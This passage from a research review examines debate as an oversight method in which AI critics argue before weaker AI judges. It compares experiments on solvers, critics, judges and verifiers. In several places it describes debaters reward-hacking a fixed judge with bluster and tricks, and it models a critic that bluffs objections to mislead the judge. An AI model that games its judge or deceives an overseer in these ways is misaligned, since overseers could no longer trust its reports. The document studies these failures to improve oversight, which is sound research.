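Kenton and colleagues think the other project's problems were too easy. At the start of training, Qwen3-30B could already solve most of them and recognise most wrong solutions, and they suspect this is why the other team limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn both skills. They also trained a more capable model, updated all of its weights and kept critiques much shorter. Any of these differences could explain why their judge held up better, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

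### Does the critic need training?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen critics, which did no better than having no critic and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. They also showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, which made reward hacking faster. Arnesen and colleagues had found that a judge benefits from reading two cases side by side, but their speakers argued for opposite answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, one solver wrote both solutions, so both could contain the same mistake or trick.

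Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different conclusion about critics in 2026. Instead of training models, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. For every pair, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a probability that the solution was right. To imitate the effect of training, they calculated what would happen if the solver drew *n* solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom among *N*, the chance of keeping it is

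$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top-ranked one has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The researchers optimised the critic in the same way, by favouring critiques that lowered the solution's score. Generating the debaters' text cost about $500 per question with 20 rebuttals to each critique.

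The 28 questions covered competitive programming, formal proofs in Lean and visual puzzles. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding an unoptimised critic generally improved accuracy. Optimising that critic made almost no further difference, though the estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

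Better critiques did help on some programming problems, usually by giving an input on which the program failed. In one case, the program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For a starting point joined to two others, the formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6 for this case and found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A second critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

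The true average is 5, since it takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other. The second critic was right that the formula fails, but its figure was also wrong. The judge had to answer in one word, so it could not write out the calculation to check it. A convincing counterexample can therefore lead a judge to the right verdict for a partly wrong reason.

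The next table compares the three experiments.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Project with the harsh critic | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, formal proofs, visual puzzles |
| Debaters | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, with one-word verdicts |
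| How the debaters improved | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection from many samples |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of adding a critic | Accuracy levelled off instead of falling | Accuracy rose, but the judge rejected more correct solutions | Accuracy generally rose, even when nobody optimised the critic |

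At least two differences could plausibly explain why an unoptimised critic worked for Arcadia Alignment but not for Kenton and colleagues. One is that selecting from existing samples works on each question separately, so the solver can't learn anything across problems. A solver trained by reinforcement learning can discover what a fixed critic overlooks and use that on every problem. The researchers at Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that they can't study this with their method.

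The other possible reason is averaging. Their score for an unoptimised critic is an average over all 50 critiques of a solution, which reduces the effect of bad ones, whereas Kenton and colleagues' solver usually faced a single critique. A follow-up analysis of the Arcadia data found that averaging over more critiques had a large effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal. If averaging is the reason, a developer could get much of the benefit by asking an untrained critic for several critiques of each solution. This would take more compute per solution but avoid the problems of training two opponents at once. Nobody seems to have tried it in a full training run.

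Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges, partly because theorists had suggested that juries would be harder to exploit. With weighted voting, human panels' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but no panel method significantly improved the accuracy of language models. When similar models discussed a case, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. The opposite happened in diverse panels. The debaters were not trained against these panels, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a jury would resist reward hacking.

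### What training the judge might change

If a critic calls every solution catastrophically wrong, a trained judge could learn from the labels to ignore such language and look for a specific error. Developers might then be able to allow longer critiques. Other debate experiments provide some evidence that training helps a judge resist manipulation. The "at first glance" trick in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* stopped working once the judge was trained too, and Arnesen and colleagues' trained judge resisted two simple attacks. But those judges chose between two answers to reading questions, and no published experiment appears to have retrained a judge against a critic that attacks open-ended solutions.

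Even a trained judge would struggle with a false objection that looked real. If the critic invents an algebraic error, the judge has to do the algebra to tell that the objection is false, and training it to ignore capital letters won't help it do that.

The judge would also need labels, so retraining it is worthwhile mainly if what it learns carries over to unlabeled problems. This seems plausible for bluster, because the tricks in these experiments worked on many different problems, and learning to ignore them might transfer just as widely. But this is a guess, and trained judges usually did worse on new questions, which is some reason for caution.

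Retraining the judge would also change what the debaters are rewarded for as they learn. With a fixed judge, Kenton and colleagues could match earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other. Both seemed to stop improving before the halfway point, with no clear sign that they were cycling between strategies. With a judge that also learns, the critic might switch from capital letters to invented quotations, then return to capitals once they had disappeared from the judge's training data. Rewards would also be harder to interpret, because a rise could come from a better solver or a more lenient judge.

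Kenton and colleagues' set-up could test much of this. Researchers could give the judge labels for half of the problems, retrain it regularly on debates about them, and train the debaters on both halves. They could then relax the word limit and track the judge's MCC on the unlabelled half. If the MCC stayed stable there, retraining would protect the judge while leaving the critic room to explain, which a word limit can't do. If it stayed stable only on the labelled half, the developer would do better to use those labels to train the solver.

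## Does debate add anything that a better verifier would not?

A developer with a good critic could use it more directly than Kenton and colleagues did. If the critic can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can, the developer could ask for its verdict and skip the debate. The critic would then be the verifier, and adding a weaker judge could only make the verdicts less accurate. For example, if Bob is right about booking programs more often than the judge, making him persuade the judge seems pointless.

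### How much one critique helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, is free to agree or disagree and explains why. Both then give rebuttals, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The researchers did not train any of the models. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer.

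The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. Unlike the judges in the QuALITY experiments, which lacked information, this judge saw the whole problem and answer, so it was limited by its ability.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with macro-F1. Like the MCC, it gives little credit for accepting everything when most answers are correct. For each kind of answer, correct or wrong, the score is

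$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + e}$$

where *h* is the number of answers of that kind that the judge labels rightly and *e* is its total number of errors. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The next table works it out for the judge Qwen3.5-35B, with the results rounded to whole programs out of 100.

| | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Errors | F1, correct | F1, wrong | Macro-F1 |
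|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 70 of 74 | 10 of 26 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Debate | 70 of 74 | 18 of 26 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

A judge that accepted all 100 programs would be right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.43. In this pairing, the whole gain comes from rejecting more wrong programs. That kind of gain is more useful if the verdicts serve as rewards, because a solver rewarded for wrong programs learns to write more of them.

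Macro-F1 also makes the gain look bigger, because accuracy here rose by only 8 points. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' post about the experiment, suspected that the measure favoured debate because consultancy makes judges accept more. The researchers replied that guessing randomly at each format's acceptance rate would give scores about one point apart, so the bias explains little. In accuracy, the three pairings that benefited gained 7.6 to 10.9 points.

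The next table has all five pairings. The last three columns are error rates, and the critic's column shows how often the critic was wrong to agree or disagree.

| Debater, then judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy, in points | Judge reading only the answer | Critic alone | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 37% | 22% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 24% | 9% | 8% |
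| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 22% | 11% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 17% | 20% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 25% | 24% | 22% |

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems, so the critic's opening accounted for nearly all of the gain. That opening contains both a verdict and reasons, and none of the formats gave the judge the verdict alone, so we don't know how much the reasons mattered.

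### When the judge used the critique

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic has to classify answers better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

One programming problem was to construct a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program rejected inputs only when *s* was below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Working alone, the Qwen judge traced through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the total can't be less than 5, and rejected the program.

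The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0, where it would print 4 instead of 1. The judge cited a special case for zero that the code did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts of correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did some checking of its own in 67% of them when it read only the answer, but in 16% when it also read the critic's opening. For the three judges that gained, the figure with a critique was at least 97%. No person has verified these labels, though a few mislabelled transcripts could not explain a drop from 67% to 16%. In both pairings without a gain, the critic had no real advantage and the judge also stopped checking, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

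Part of debate's benefit in the larger Qwen pairing came from a poor baseline. The researchers had prompted the judge to be sceptical and to verify everything independently, which made it worse at judging without a critic. With a simpler prompt, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Consultancy can also be a weak baseline because it can make the judge worse. In mathematics pairings the researchers added later, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it read only the answer, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, so debate beat consultancy only because consultancy had lowered the judge's score.

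### The case for dropping the judge

The error rates support the objection. In every pairing, the judge's accuracy after a debate was within three points of whichever had been more accurate alone, the judge or the critic. That is mildly useful to a developer who doesn't know which is more accurate, but a small labelled sample would settle the question, and Elasky and colleagues recommend collecting one before using debate.

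They also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that played the critic. The table shows macro-F1 on the programming problems.

| | Original judge prompt | Simpler judge prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 35B judge, answer only | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 122B judge, answer only | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 35B judge with one critique | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 122B judge with one critique | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The larger verifier alone achieves about three quarters of the gain from the critique under the original prompt. Changing the small judge's prompt achieves almost half of it, without extra compute. The critique's remaining advantage is real but may have little to do with debate. The critic's own verdicts work out at about 0.86, higher than the same model scored as a judge. One likely reason is that the critic's instructions were better suited to checking programs. The researchers mention coaching it to list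 difficult inputs and trace them one by one, and a developer could give a lone verifier the same instructions. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also made this point, calling the design "a scaffolded grader", and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

An experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears directly on the objection. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, using ground-truth labels, in two separate runs. In one, they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other, they rewarded it when the frozen judge reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

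The two rewards are not on the same scale, so the size of the difference means little. But the critic evidently could learn to recognise wrong solutions, and much of that ability did not improve the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Their rules may have made persuasion harder still, because the judge ruled on the final answer and not on the reasoning. A solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer, so even after the critic exposes the step, the judge has to solve the problem itself to check the answer. A developer who has labelled solutions would do better to train this critic as a classifier and use its verdicts directly.

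### What if nobody can trust the critic?

All of this assumes that the critic says what it believes. A made-up example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, the judge alone is right 70% of the time, and the critic would be right 85% of the time. Suppose also that each is equally reliable on correct and wrong solutions, and that their errors are independent.

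If the critic reports honestly, the judge should adopt its verdict, because the critic is right 71% of the time when the two disagree. Accuracy is then 85%, with no contribution from the judge.

Now pay the critic only when the judge rejects the solution. It objects every time, and an objection becomes equally likely whether the solution is right or wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

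which is what the judge believed before the critic spoke. If it goes on adopting the critic's verdict, it rejects everything and is right half the time.

The critic is as knowledgeable as before, but only its argument can convey what it knows. Suppose it finds a real flaw in 85% of wrong solutions and has to bluff about all the others, including every correct one. The judge rules purely on whether the objection holds up. It upholds 90% of real flaws and dismisses a share *d* of the bluffs. Its accuracy is then

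$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15\,(1 - d)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d \;=\; 0.4575 + 0.425\,d$$

| Critic | Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Adopts its verdict | 85% |
| Always objects | Adopts its verdict | 50% |
| Always objects | Ignores it | 70% |
| Always objects | Checks the argument and dismisses 50% of bluffs | 67% |
| Always objects | Checks the argument and dismisses 80% of bluffs | 80% |

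Listening to this critic helps only if the judge sees through more than 57% of its bluffs, and the judge would have to see through 92% to match the honest critic. Debate is therefore a poor substitute for a trustworthy verifier, but it can still make an untrustworthy one somewhat useful.

Kenton and colleagues' main experiment comes close to the second case. The trained critic rarely conceded under either prompt, so the judge could learn very little from the fact that it objected, yet the critic still protected the judge's verdicts. Either the critic's arguments helped the judge, or the prospect of criticism kept the solver from developing its tricks. A verifier that only gave its verdict in private would probably have done neither.

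*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) makes the same point about measurement. Because current models are mostly truthful, a judge that always accepted the stronger model's answer would score higher on accuracy than any protocol with a weak judge, yet it would provide no oversight. The paper therefore proposes measuring how much more reward a model receives for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. A judge that accepts whatever it is told scores zero on this measure because it rewards both equally.

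By that standard, Elasky and colleagues' results are hard to interpret, since their critics had no incentive to mislead. They report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder problems, which both the critic and the judge are more likely to get wrong. But a judge that depends this much on the critic could perform poorly if the critic were misleading.

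One response is to reward the critic in a way that keeps its verdict informative. The discussion in *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a game in which the critic gains or loses reward only when it disagrees with the proposer, except that both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. When the critic is likely to lose an argument over a correct solution, it therefore does better to agree. But the judge still decides who was right, so a critic that can fool the judge would again gain reward by objecting to a correct solution. The researchers plan to train models on this game but have not reported results.

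The other way to get an honest verdict is to train the critic on labels. A critic trained to classify, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' test, is not rewarded for objecting to everything. But that critic was the same kind of model as the solver, and the developer can confirm its honesty only on questions with known answers. A weak, trusted verifier avoids this problem but knows less. Debate is a way to use the stronger model's knowledge while relying only on the weaker model's judgment.

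The arguments in a debate are also useful after the verdict. Elasky and colleagues used debates to look for faults in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. A model read each debate along with the task's specification and tests, and flagged problems in 646 tasks. One specification called for a series of dates with both ends included, which makes ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and failed the test. A verifier trained on such labels would learn the test's mistake, while a written argument gives people a chance to notice it. The researchers didn't try the same search without debates, so they can't say how many of the faults they would have missed that way.

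### What happens at equal cost?

Elasky and colleagues estimate the cost of each format after the proposer has written its answer. In the larger Qwen pairing, a verdict from the judge alone cost 1.6 cents per problem, a verdict after one critique cost 2.1 cents, and a full debate cost 5.9 cents. With the Claude models, they cost 43 cents, 76 cents and $1.55. A developer who keeps the critique but drops the rebuttals therefore gets the whole benefit of a debate for between a third and half of the price.

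The computation used for one critique would not have let either judge vote twice by itself. A full debate used enough for three votes, but the researchers don't report how well that would have worked. To control for computation, they gave the judge two consultants, each of which wrote and defended a separate answer. This made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pair, and it lowered macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.64 with the smaller pair. It's a reasonable control for the amount of text, but the extra computation went into producing and defending answers, while the objection is about using it to check them.

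More votes would help only on programs that the judge gets right more than half the time. If a judge wrongly accepts a particular program 40% of the time, a majority of five votes accepts it 32% of the time. If the judge wrongly accepts it 60% of the time, the majority accepts it 68% of the time. A judge that habitually misses the second neighbour in the booking program will miss it in most of its votes, so a critic that mentions the neighbour once can help more than any number of extra votes.

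Most comparisons at equal compute concern cooperative debate, which has no judge. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token generated by seven reasoning methods, including a debate among three copies of the model. The paper compared each method with the simplest alternative, asking the question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. On two mathematics benchmarks, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods was reliably better than this alternative. *Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise attributes most of the gains from cooperative debate to majority voting. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9%.

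Mirzaei also tested self-verification, in which a model wrote eight solutions and then picked the best. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the pick was 8 to 11 points worse than taking the most common answer among the same eight. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was no more than 2 points and could have been due to chance. A weak verifier can evidently waste good samples. But taking the most common answer works only when answers can match exactly, so it can't be used for programs, proofs or essays, which are what a developer would most want to oversee.

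*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared voting and debate among small models that judged whether solutions were correct rather than producing them. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Majority votes among the top judges added only 0.06 points, and having judges critique one another's verdicts lowered accuracy in every configuration. But the judges had the reference answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers, and arguments could give them little new information.

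Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* includes the control that most closely matches judged debate. The researchers gave the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal had used, and let the judge choose among its solutions without a critic. Debate still produced more accurate solutions on the programming problems and visual puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs in Lean. This is good evidence that critiques can help more than the same number of extra thinking tokens, at least on 28 questions, but the control gave those tokens to the solver, not the verifier.

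Kenton and colleagues' judge voted eight times whether or not there was a critic, so extra voting can't explain debate's advantage there. The extra training that debate needed can't explain it either, because the solver without a critic only got worse with more training. A larger judge might have closed the gap, but they don't report testing one.

The missing comparison would give four methods the same answers to check and the same budget for each: a weak judge that votes repeatedly, a larger verifier with the critic's checking instructions, a verifier trained on labels, and a weak judge that reads a single critique. The experimenters would then repeat the comparison with critics and large verifiers trained to get wrong answers accepted. They would have to train every method equally carefully, since Hammond and Adam-Day's lone verifier became much more competitive once they fixed its training.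 Elasky and colleagues' published transcripts already contain the answers and critiques for the half of the experiment without this adversarial training, so adding the repeated votes would take little compute.
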